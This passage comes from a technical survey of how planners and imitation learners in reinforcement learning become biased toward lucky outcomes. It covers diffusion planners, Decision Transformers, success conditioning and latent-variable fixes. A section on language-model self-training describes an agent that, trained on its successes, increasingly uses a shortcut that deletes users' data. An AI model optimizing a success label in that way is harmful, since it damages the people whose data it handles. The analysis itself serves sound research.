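where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice of action is. The value of an action is again its reward plus the ordinary average of what follows, so the gamble scores 0.6 at every temperature. A soft preference for the best option remains, but it applies only to actions, which the agent really can choose.

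The table compares the two methods on the gamble, assuming that the two actions start with equal odds and that the agent draws its action at random from the inferred probabilities.

| Temperature | Inferred chance of winning | Gamble's score, exact inference | How often it gambles | Gamble's score, repaired | How often it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 2.84 | nearly always | 0.6 | 2% |
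| 1 | 0.83 | 1.57 | 64% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 49% | 0.6 | 49% |

Under exact inference, the temperature controls both how strictly the agent follows its scores and how much luck distorts them. At a high temperature, the scores are accurate but the agent acts almost at random. As the temperature falls, the agent follows its scores more closely, but they become less accurate. With the repair, lowering the temperature simply brings the agent closer to expected-value planning.

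The repair replaces exact inference with the best approximate policy that leaves the odds unchanged. Levine concedes that this departure from the original framework is "a bit unsatisfying". Granados and colleagues add that the repaired method can produce policies that are too random, as the 40% in the table suggests. The method also ignores how much results vary around their average, which matters when the agent should be cautious.

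Arriojas and colleagues keep exact inference and still get the repaired policy by changing the problem beforehand so that the distortion cancels out. In the gamble, this means entering the chance of winning as about 1.2% instead of 20%, so that assuming success raises it to exactly 20%. A bonus of about 0.39 for gambling then brings the gamble's score back to 0.6. In longer problems, the right changes depend on the values of later states, which in turn depend on the changes, so an algorithm has to find both together. Arriojas and colleagues tested their algorithm on problems small enough to list every state in a table.

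### Planners that draw the whole future at once

A popular family of learned planners, built on diffusion models, returned to the uncorrected form of inference. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to real examples. After training, it can turn pure noise into a new example in many small steps. Image generators work this way. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) trained such a model on recorded trajectories and called it Diffuser.

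Diffuser treats a trajectory as a grid with one column per time step, each containing a state and an action. It generates all the columns together, so it produces early actions at the same time as later states. To obtain a good plan, Diffuser uses a second network trained to predict a trajectory's total reward. At each denoising step, it uses this network to shift the whole grid in the direction that raises the predicted reward. It fixes the state in the first column to the current state, executes the first action of the finished plan, and then plans again.

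Janner and colleagues derive this guidance from Levine's optimality variable, and *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, a 2025 review, gives the same derivation. The guidance shifts the states in a plan as well as the actions. Janner and colleagues assume that each state and action lead to exactly one next state, so luck can't affect the states. If luck did affect the recorded trajectories, guidance favors the lucky ones. Suppose half the recordings contain the gamble, so a tenth of all recordings contain a win. With exact guidance at temperature 1, 53% of the generated plans would contain a win.

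Generating everything together can also break non-anticipativity. In the two-door problem, most guided plans would show the agent choosing the door with the prize, although the agent can't know which door that is. For tasks with a destination, Diffuser fixes the first and final states and fills in the steps between them. This assumes that the agent arrives, so the model generates whatever chance outcomes are needed to get it there.

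Diffuser did very well on benchmarks that reward long-range planning. In three mazes it scored between 113.9 and 123.0, where 100 is the level of a reference expert, while the best competing method scored between 34.9 and 58.6. On simulated walking and running tasks it averaged 77.5, about the same as the best older methods. These scores don't show how it would handle chance, because assuming success does not hurt a planner's performance when the results of its actions are predictable.

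*Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that replans when something unexpected happens. The program repeatedly uses the diffusion model to estimate how likely the current plan is, given what has happened so far. If a door turns out to be locked, the estimate falls. If it falls slightly, the program adds a little noise to the old plan and denoises it again. If it falls a lot, the program makes a new plan from scratch. The method scored 38% higher than earlier diffusion planners on the mazes, and Zhou and colleagues also report gains on locomotion tasks that they class as stochastic. Like FF-Replan, the program can recover from a locked door, but nothing makes it avoid an irreversible gamble beforehand.

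*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem that sounds similar but has a different source. Its "stochastic risks" come from the diffusion model, which sometimes generates impossible plans. In one maze, 5 of 64 plans went through walls. The method merges similar states from many generated plans into a tree, gives more weight to states that appear in more plans, and heads for the next state with the most weight. If each plan independently has a less than one-half chance of being faulty, the chance of following a faulty plan falls toward zero as the number of plans grows.

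This voting raised Diffuser's average from 119.5 to 126.2 in the standard mazes, from 51.4 to 60.2 in block stacking and from 77.5 to 81.3 in locomotion. It also let planning run more than three times as fast, because the tree still worked with lower-quality plans. But none of the tests added chance to the environment, and voting wouldn't remove the bias toward luck, because that bias affects every plan in the same way. In the gamble, 53% of the guided plans would show a win, 36% the safe action and 11% a loss. The tree would therefore select the path to the win, and sampling more plans would only make that choice more certain.

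Later work has mostly tried to make the plans physically possible. *Dynamics-aware Diffusion Models for Planning and Control* (2025) adjusts the plan after each denoising step so that it satisfies the system's equations of motion. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) points out that diffusion models don't fully satisfy hard constraints, especially after training on data from random environments. Its method generates several plans and executes the one a separate network rates as most viable. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) guides plans with a learned model of the environment as well as reward.

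These measures help against impossible futures, but a lucky future, such as winning the gamble, is possible under the rules of the environment, so a feasibility check would accept it. Penalizing unlikely transitions would help somewhat. If the guidance included the true odds a second time, the inferred chance of winning in the example would fall from 0.83 to 0.56, which is still almost three times the true chance.

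Some recent planners do not address this problem. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) assumes that each action has one certain result. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates several guided plans at each step and follows the one with the highest predicted return. When outcomes are random, choosing the highest-scoring plan favors lucky outcomes even without guidance. If a tenth of unguided plans show a win, the chance that at least one of 64 does is 99.9%, and the planner would choose a winning plan. Models that imitate high-return recordings, or that generate video and actions together, can become biased toward lucky outcomes in related ways.

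### Seeking or avoiding risk on purpose

The exponential average can also be a deliberate choice. Granados and colleagues trace it to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson on decisions that take risk into account. When the temperature $\alpha$ is large, the score is approximately the average return plus the variance divided by $2\alpha$, so variability raises the score if the temperature is positive and lowers it if the temperature is negative.

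Granados and colleagues illustrate this with three options. The table gives each option's score at two temperatures.

| Option | Average | Score at temperature 1 | Score at temperature −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 with probability 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| 10 with probability 0.1 | 1 | 7.7 | 0.11 |

A risk-seeking agent takes the long shot, a cautious agent takes the sure reward, and an expected-value planner takes the middle option. Reversing the sign also gives milder caution than worst-case planning. At temperature −1, the original gamble for 3 scores 0.21 when the chance of winning is 0.2, so the agent declines it. When the chance is 0.9, the gamble scores 1.93 and the agent takes it, whereas a worst-case planner would still decline.

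The algorithm in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* learns one model of how the environment behaves and a second, distorted copy. The copy leans toward good outcomes for a risk-seeking agent and bad ones for a cautious agent, with a penalty for differing greatly from the first model. The agent learns its policy from experience generated by the copy. In tasks with continuous movement, the researchers dropped the penalty from the agent's value estimates because it made learning unstable. They also found that a separate value estimate, trained only on real experience, could keep the copy from becoming too optimistic or too pessimistic.

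The first test of the algorithm used a grid with a cliff, where moves sometimes went in a random direction. Over 1,000 episodes, the risk-seeking agent took the shortest path and occasionally fell, while the cautious agent took a longer route and avoided the cliff entirely. In another task, the agent earned up to 100 points for leaving a square through the bottom edge near a corner, but lost 100 if it drifted out through a side. It mostly aimed for the corners at temperature 2, stayed near the middle at −2, and usually aimed somewhere in between at 100.

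The researchers also used three simulated robot tasks, adding a random reward with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 in part of each. An expected-value planner would have no reason to seek or avoid this reward. Across ten runs per task, the cautious agents learned to stay out of the noisy areas and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. The user still has to choose how much risk to accept, though the researchers propose adjusting the temperature automatically to limit how much the distorted copy differs from the real model.

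Optimism has another use when an agent doesn't yet know the odds. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, Brendan O'Donoghue, Ian Osband and Catalin Ionescu object that the usual inference approach leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its own model. Levine's repair doesn't address this. Suppose the gamble's chance of winning is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the agent considers both equally likely. The average chance is 0.3, which makes the gamble worth 0.9, so an expected-value planner that looks only at the next reward takes the safe reward of 1 every time. It never finds out whether the chance is 0.5, which would make the gamble worth 1.5.

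An agent that is optimistic about the unknown chance would try the gamble and learn from the results. *Tractable Optimism* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of exploration to control as inference. The standard optimistic method keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and plans with whichever predicts the best result. If that result doesn't appear, the new data rule out the model that predicted it, so the optimism corrects itself. Under suitable assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. But the method requires a joint search over policies and models, which is usually too hard to carry out exactly.

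Bhole and colleagues replace the fixed set of models with a penalty for moving away from the current best estimate, which gives the same exponential average as before. When the only uncertainty is about the model, the score is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[J] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[J]$$

where $J$ is the expected return under each possible model and $\lambda$ is one divided by the temperature. The second term is a bonus for policies whose value the agent is unsure of. In the example, $J$ is either 0.3 or 1.5, so with $\lambda = 1$ the gamble scores 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08 and the agent tries it.

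This works because the uncertainty is about a fact that the agent can learn. But the general formula penalizes changes to the predicted outcomes in the same way whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. An agent that knew the odds were exactly 0.2 would still value the gamble at 1.57 if $\lambda$ stayed at 1, and further data wouldn't correct it. To avoid this, $\lambda$ has to shrink as the agent learns. *Tractable Optimism* contains no experiments, and its open questions include how to schedule $\lambda$, whether the guarantee of a shrinking shortfall still holds under the approximation, and how to explore safely when the uncertain options may be dangerous.

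## Decision Transformers that imitate lucky trajectories

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that chooses actions by imitating past behavior. The user specifies a target reward, and the network takes the actions that preceded that much reward in its training data. It has no explicit planner and never searches over disturbances. But some of the high rewards in the data came from luck, and the network imitates the actions that preceded them whether or not those actions were good.

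### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Decision Transformer* for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't experiment. For each step of a recorded trajectory, they compute the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. They write the trajectory as a sequence, with each step's return-to-go before its state and action. They then train a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict each action from what comes before it. The network therefore learns which actions were common when the return-to-go was high and which were common when it was low.

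The trained network produces actions through return conditioning. A user enters a target return, such as an expert's score, and the network outputs an action based on that target and the current state. The program then subtracts the resulting reward from the target and runs the network again to get the next action.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of roads in which every step costs 1. They trained the model only on random walks, but when they asked for the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. They also tested it on recordings of three simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark. It averaged 74.7, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the average value of each action, scored 63.9, and imitating all the recordings equally scored 46.4.

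Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a network learns if it has unlimited data. Let $\beta$ be the policy that produced the recordings and $g$ the requested return. By Bayes' rule, the network chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

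The fraction favors actions that often led to a return of exactly $g$, regardless of the returns they led to the rest of the time.

In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3, only the gamble ever returns 3, so a Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 3 always gambles and averages 0.6. A joint optimizer makes the same choice because it searches over the disturbance, whereas the Decision Transformer makes it because a target return of 3 matches only trajectories in which the agent gambled and won.

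### Why more data doesn't help

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem in a small gambling environment. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The milder gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The recordings come from an agent that chose each of the three actions equally often.

Of the trajectories that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure reward and one third took the milder gamble. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. In the experiment, even the best target return gave an average of −0.02.

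With more recordings, the network would copy the same proportions more accurately. The losing gambles are in the data too, but they have different returns, so the network does not imitate them when the user asks for a return of 1. Paster and colleagues also found that more data didn't help in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where training on all 5 million recorded steps gave no better results than training on 5% of them.

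They also prove which goals an agent can reach reliably by this kind of imitation. A goal is a label $z$ that a trajectory can have, such as its return or its final state. If the recordings include the goal and the network copies the recorded actions exactly, the agent always reaches the goal if and only if, at every step,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

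The left side is the ordinary probability of the next state. The right side is its probability among trajectories with the label $z$, which corresponds to the posterior dynamics of control as inference. If the two are equal, the label contains no information about luck, and an agent that copies the actions will produce the same kinds of trajectories. If they differ, the recorded successes depended on luck that the agent can't reproduce.

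An earlier version of the theorem used only the latest state and action instead of the whole history. Dichotomy of Control, a paper on a related method, identified a counterexample, and Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem.

### Labels without luck

Paster and colleagues' fix, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with a label that doesn't depend on luck. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, and a second predicts each next state from the history, the latest action and the cluster. Training penalizes the first network whenever the cluster improves this prediction, which pushes information about luck out of the clusters. Putting every trajectory in one cluster would also avoid the penalty, so training also rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions.

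ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains a Decision Transformer with these averages instead of the original returns. In the safe-or-gamble example, a good clustering has one cluster for each action. Winning and losing gambles both get the label 0.6, and the safe action gets 1. The highest return a user can ask for is now 1, and the agent earns it by choosing the safe action.

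The table gives the best average result of each method in three games of chance. The highest possible score in each is 1.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the agent moves first and can always win by playing well. The opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of not blocking the rightmost column, in which case the agent can win quickly by filling it. Half the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only used the rightmost column. Both kinds of win have a return of 1, so the Decision Transformer imitated both. With a simpler network in place of the transformer, return conditioning scored only 0.24, while ESPER still scored 0.99.

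ESPER's results were also closer to what the user asked for. In the game 2048, the user could set it to win anywhere from about 30% to 80% of games. This control is valuable when testing different targets in the real environment would be costly or dangerous.

The repair depends on predicting the next state well, because a poor prediction network can't detect that a cluster contains information about luck. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to its settings, and different runs can produce different clusters. When nothing is random, ESPER can put each trajectory in its own cluster, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary Decision Transformer.

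### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which return conditioning comes close to delivering what the user asks for. The requested return must be reasonably common in the recordings, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the target must fall by exactly the reward received at each step. Decision Transformers already meet the last condition. If each reward is between 0 and 1, then

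$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest probability that an action has an unusual result, $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, over the possible starting states, that a recording earned the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps.

Suppose the task has one step and unusual results occur 1% of the time. If half the recordings reached the requested return, the average shortfall is at most 0.04. If only 1% did, the limit is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because the return can't exceed 1. Even in a nearly deterministic environment, a return may be rare because reaching it took unusual luck.

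A lower target often helps. In the safe-or-gamble example, a Decision Transformer asked for exactly 1 always plays safe, because the gamble never pays exactly 1. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no target works. Suppose a good action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad action pays 1 with probability 0.1. The recorded agent chose the good action only 10% of the time and the bad action the other 90%. Wins from the two actions are then equally common in the data, so an agent asked for 1 chooses each action half the time. It averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9.

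Methods based on dynamic programming calculate the average value of each action from the values of the states it leads to, so they don't need a nearly deterministic environment. They can also join the good start of one trajectory to the good end of another. This is called stitching, and return conditioning generally can't do it.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds stitching by resetting the target at every step to the best return that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state. In a deterministic environment, the agent can earn that return again by repeating the same actions. If outcomes are random, the best recorded return may just be the luckiest one. In the safe-or-gamble example, the best recorded return is 3, so an agent that followed the rule exactly would always gamble.

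In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study an agent that repeatedly collects new trajectories and retrains on them. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, the agent becomes nearly optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In noisier environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a sudden change in performance. They note that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed an early version of return conditioning in 2019, had already recognized the problem with random environments and suggested using expected returns instead.

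### Imitating success can't lower the success rate

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, takes a more favorable view of a closely related method, in which an agent labels each trajectory as a success or a failure and imitates the actions in the successes. Russo agrees that this doesn't generally find the best policy, but proves that if the agent imitates the successes exactly, its success rate can't fall.

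Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy, $Q(s,a)$ the chance of success after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the average chance of success in that state. The new policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

An action becomes more common if its chance of success is above average and less common if it is below. Luck does no harm here because $Q$ already averages over it. An action that succeeds 20% of the time appears in the successful trajectories only 20% as often as it would if it always succeeded.

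How much the policy improves depends on action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. Russo defines it as

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{average of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

with actions drawn from the original policy. If there is only one decision, the success rate rises from $V$ to $V(1+\mathcal{I})$. Since $\mathcal{I}$ is a square, it can't be negative. In longer problems, the chance of success from each state rises by at least this proportion, because the agent also makes better decisions later on.

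Russo's main theorem relates this method to trust-region methods, which look for the best improvement they can make without moving too far from the current policy. Here the distance between policies is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The distance between the two policies is large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took. Trust-region methods usually estimate improvement as if the agent would keep visiting the same states as before. By that estimate, imitating successes gives the largest improvement possible within a limit on how far the policy can move. The limit equals the average action-influence over the states in successful trajectories, so the data determine it automatically. At every state, the distance the policy moves equals that state's action-influence, and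 so does the relative gain from changing the policy at that step alone.

When actions have little influence, the method therefore fails by barely changing the policy. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that starts by playing each half the time has a success rate of 0.5. After imitating its successes, it plays the better machine 50.5% of the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.50005. The gain is only 1% of the possible improvement. The action-influence is 0.0001, so a developer can see that little has changed by comparing the old and new policies, without running the new one.

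Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of the best one, while Russo measures how much it improves on the original. By Russo's measure, the case in which no target return works looks better. The recorded agent had a success rate of only 0.18, so reaching 0.5 is a large improvement even though 0.9 is possible.

Repeating the process can close the remaining gap, but it cannot introduce actions the original policy never took. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that in a broad class of problems, repeated exact updates approach the best policy possible within that limit. In the case above, the success rate goes from 0.18 to 0.5, then 0.82, then 0.89. With the two slot machines, the agent needs about 230 rounds before it plays the better one 99% of the time.

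### Choosing what counts as success

Russo's guarantee applies to success as the label defines it. If the label is a poor measure of what the user wants, the agent can achieve labeled success more often while serving the user less well.

Suppose an agent in the safe-or-gamble example starts by gambling half the time, so its average return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The table shows the effect of one round of imitation under three definitions of success.

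| Definition of success | Action-influence | How often it gambles afterward | Change in success rate | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A return of 3 | 1 | always | 10% to 20% | 0.60 |
| A return of at least 1 | 0.44 | 1 time in 6 | 60% to 87% | 0.93 |
| Random, with probability return/3 | 0.06 | 3 times in 8 | 27% to 28% | 0.85 |

The success rate rises in every row, as Russo proves it must. With the target of 3, it doubles, but the average return falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because this definition of success treats a sure reward of 1 as a failure. Paster and colleagues describe this mistake. If a return of at least 1 counts as success, the agent still imitates some lucky gambles, but it imitates the safe action five times as often as the gamble because the safe action always succeeds.

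The last row uses what Russo calls a faithful label. A program scales returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The success rate is then proportional to the average return, so improving one improves the other. This keeps the agent from choosing a worse policy, but the improvement is often small.

Russo gives a formula for how another label compares with the faithful one. At each state,

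$$\frac{\text{gain with the other label}}{\text{gain with the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}} \times \text{correlation}$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is the action-influence under the other label, and the correlation shows how well the two labels agree about which actions are good. In the table, the faithful label gains 0.05. Counting any return of at least 1 as success makes the square root about 2.67 and the correlation 1, for a gain of 0.13. Counting only a return of 3 makes the square root 4 and the correlation −1, for a loss of 0.2. A strong influence on the wrong measure of success therefore makes the agent worse faster.

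The formula explains why developers often get good results by imitating only trajectories above some threshold, and why raising the threshold can make the results worse. Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 slot machines. One pays about 0.9 nearly every time, while the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. With a moderately high threshold, the agent favors the reliable machine, and its average return improves much more than it does with the faithful label. If the threshold is too high, the reliable machine rarely exceeds it, and the agent starts to prefer the most variable of the others.

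Where chance plays little part, imitating only the trajectories above a return threshold can work as well as a Decision Transformer. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simpler network this way on walking and running tasks from D4RL, changed so that all the reward came at the end. Imitating the top 10% of trajectories scored 78.2 on average, compared with 75.4 for a Decision Transformer. In two robot-arm tasks, imitating only the successes worked 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the Decision Transformer. The simpler network also trained about three times as fast. But these results don't show that thresholds are safe in random environments, because Paster and colleagues classify D4RL's locomotion tasks as deterministic or nearly so.

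### Training language models on their own successes

Developers often improve a language model by having it write many answers, keeping the correct ones and training it on those. Russo treats this as another case of imitating success. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Adding a given token to the text always has the same result, so the environment is deterministic. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, but these choices are actions it can repeat.

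For this reason, if the grading is consistent, a correct answer to a given prompt can't depend on luck from outside the model. The model may have guessed, but the same tokens would be correct again. Learning to repeat a guess may not help it answer other questions, though. If a human grader's ratings vary, some successes will also reflect a generous rating.

This changes when a model uses tools or acts in a live environment. A search may miss the right page, a website may be down, or a customer may reply unexpectedly. The successful transcripts then contain what Russo calls "lucky draws" as well as good actions. Exact imitation still can't lower the success rate, but two other problems can arise.

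Real training uses a limited number of transcripts, and the successful ones contain too few examples of recovering from bad luck. Suppose a search works half the time and the model rarely finishes the task without it. Nearly all the successful transcripts will show the search working, so the model will have few examples of how to handle a failed search, even though half its searches will fail in use. Russo's limit on the harm from imperfect imitation gets weaker as this mismatch between training and use grows. Ordinary text generation has no such mismatch. If developers also train the model to predict the search results in these transcripts, it will learn that searches nearly always work.

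A simple success label also doesn't record how bad the failures are. Suppose an agent can update a database in two ways. The careful method works 90% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. A shortcut works 95% of the time but deletes the data if another user is editing. If the agent starts by using each method half the time, it will use the shortcut slightly more after one round of training on its successes, and almost always after many rounds. Its success rate rises, as Russo's theorem guarantees, but it also deletes data more often.

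A faithful label would correct this. If a successful update is worth 1, a harmless failure 0.9 and a deleted database 0, the careful method averages 0.99 and the shortcut 0.95. The developers would then keep 90% of the harmless failures in the training data along with all the successes, and training would favor the careful method.

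## Learned models that separate the agent's choices from chance

Many learned models compress a recorded trajectory into a latent variable $z$, a short code from which other networks can reconstruct what happened. During training, an encoder network computes $z$ from the whole trajectory, which contains both the agent's actions and the results of chance. Ordinary training doesn't make the encoder separate the two, so a single value of $z$ can encode both the agent's decision to gamble and the fact that it won. A planner that picks the $z$ with the highest predicted return may therefore be counting on a lucky outcome that its actions can't guarantee.

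In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3, an encoder could describe every recording perfectly with three values: "safe", "gamble and lose" and "gamble and win". Their returns are 1, 0 and 3, so the planner would pick "gamble and win". Planning requires only two values, "safe" and "gamble", like ESPER's clusters.

Separating the agent's choices from chance is harder in longer tasks because later actions respond to earlier chance events. If a walker slips to the left and then steps right to correct it, a latent variable that records the step also reveals the slip.

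### Keeping luck out of the latent

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, tackle the problem for agents that learn by imitating recordings. Their encoder $q$ produces $z$ from a trajectory $\tau$, and a policy $\pi$ learns to predict each action from $z$, the current state $s_t$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier steps. Training minimizes the prediction error

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\; z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, s_t, z)\Big]$$

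under two constraints, which must hold at every step:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0 \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The constraints require that $z$ add no information about the reward $r_t$ or the next state once the history, state and action are known. The gamble's outcome has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The label "gamble and win" removes all of it and breaks the constraint, while the label "gamble" removes none.

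Earlier methods usually limited the total amount of information in $z$ with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. This penalty applies equally to information about actions and about luck, so a penalty strong enough to remove luck from $z$ also prevents $z$ from distinguishing different behaviors.

Yang and colleagues enforce their constraints with an extra network that learns to pick the real reward and next state out of random alternatives, given $z$ and the history. Training penalizes the encoder whenever $z$ makes this easier. Another network, $V$, learns the average return for each $z$. To act, the agent samples many values of $z$ and follows the policy for the one with the highest $V(z)$. Unlike ESPER, the method also keeps luck in the rewards out of $z$ and doesn't merge two behaviors that have the same average return.

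The main theorem guarantees consistency, meaning that $V(z)$ equals the average return the agent really gets by following $z$. The constraints remove $z$ from the probabilities of rewards and next states, so among recordings with a given $z$,

$$P(\tau \mid z) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t, s_t, z)\; P(r_t \mid h_t, s_t, a_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

This is also the probability of the trajectory when the agent follows the policy in the real environment, so the agent reproduces the recorded mixture of good and bad luck.

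The theorem assumes that the networks fit the data perfectly and that outcomes in the data have the same odds as in the environment. Small datasets can break the second assumption. If the recordings contain only two gambles, there is a 4% chance that both won. If both did, gambling appears to guarantee a 3, and the label "gamble" satisfies both constraints. In long tasks almost every history occurs only once, so the networks have to estimate what was luck by comparing similar histories.

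Consistency also doesn't make the policy optimal. The method can choose only among behaviors the encoder has distinguished, and Yang and colleagues say it still can't join the good parts of different trajectories.

### Tests with added randomness

Yang and colleagues began with the earlier problem in which no target return works for a Decision Transformer, but varied the odds. The better action gave a reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and the worse one with probability $p$, and the agent in the recorded data chose the better action a fraction $p$ of the time. With 1,000 recorded choices, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average reward at every $p$ tested from 0.1 to 0.5. A latent model with the ordinary penalty did about as well when $p$ was small, but near 0.5 its results depended on the penalty's strength.

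FrozenLake is a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories at each level of slipperiness and replaced 30%, 50% or 70% of the agent's decisions with random ones. At 30%, all the methods performed similarly. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did best at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the Decision Transformer and the ordinary latent model were hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. Separating choices from chance therefore helped most when the recordings contained few good decisions to copy.

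The last tests used simulated robots, with random noise added to their movements or, in a maze task, to their rewards. Both latent models generally beat the Decision Transformer over five training runs. Dichotomy of Control had its clearest advantage on the harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid. The ordinary latent model needed its penalty tuned for each task and failed on a reaching task at one common penalty setting.

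These results are from 2022, but later work on Decision Transformers still relies on the same few ideas. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reviews fixes for over-optimism and lists Dichotomy of Control, ESPER and a method that replaces the target return with a measure of how much better an action is than average.

### A driving planner with two latents

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses two latent variables to separate the agent's choices from chance. It responds partly to Trajectory Transformer, a 2021 model that treats states, actions and rewards as one sequence, much as a language model treats words. To plan, Trajectory Transformer generates many continuations and keeps those with the highest predicted returns. In the paper's example, this search selects an action that yields 10 or −10 with equal probability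 over one that yields 6 or 4, because one continuation ends in 10.

Their planner, SPLT, has a policy latent $z^\pi$ for the car's behavior, such as following closely or keeping its distance. Its world latent $z^w$ covers everything else, such as whether an oncoming car will turn. Each latent consists of at most four binary variables, which gives up to 16 policies and 16 worlds. For each pair, one network predicts the car's next action from $z^\pi$ and the states so far, and another predicts what happens next from $z^w$ and the actions so far. The two networks alternate until they reach the end of the planning horizon. If $\hat{R}_{ij}$ is the predicted return of policy $i$ in world $j$, the planner chooses the policy that achieves

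$$\max_i \min_j \hat{R}_{ij}$$

The planner then takes the first action and plans again. It keeps both latents fixed throughout each future, so it simulates at most 256 futures.

In a toy test, the car follows another vehicle for ten seconds. Half the time the vehicle ahead speeds up, and half the time it brakes as late as possible to stop just before the 70-metre mark. The car earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. Villaflor and colleagues trained every method on recordings of controllers that ranged from very cautious to reckless.

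| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| SPLT, assuming the best world | 46.6 | 69% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
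| Best recorded controller | 78.6 | 100% |

When its target was the highest recorded return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leader braked. The Trajectory Transformer avoided crashes only when its search was too limited to improve much on imitation.

The researchers also used CARLA, a driving simulator. In its NoCrash test, the planners trained on recordings from one town and drove through heavy traffic in another. The Leaderboard test adds lane changes and highway driving.

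| Method | NoCrash success | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3% | 68.5 | 1.9 |
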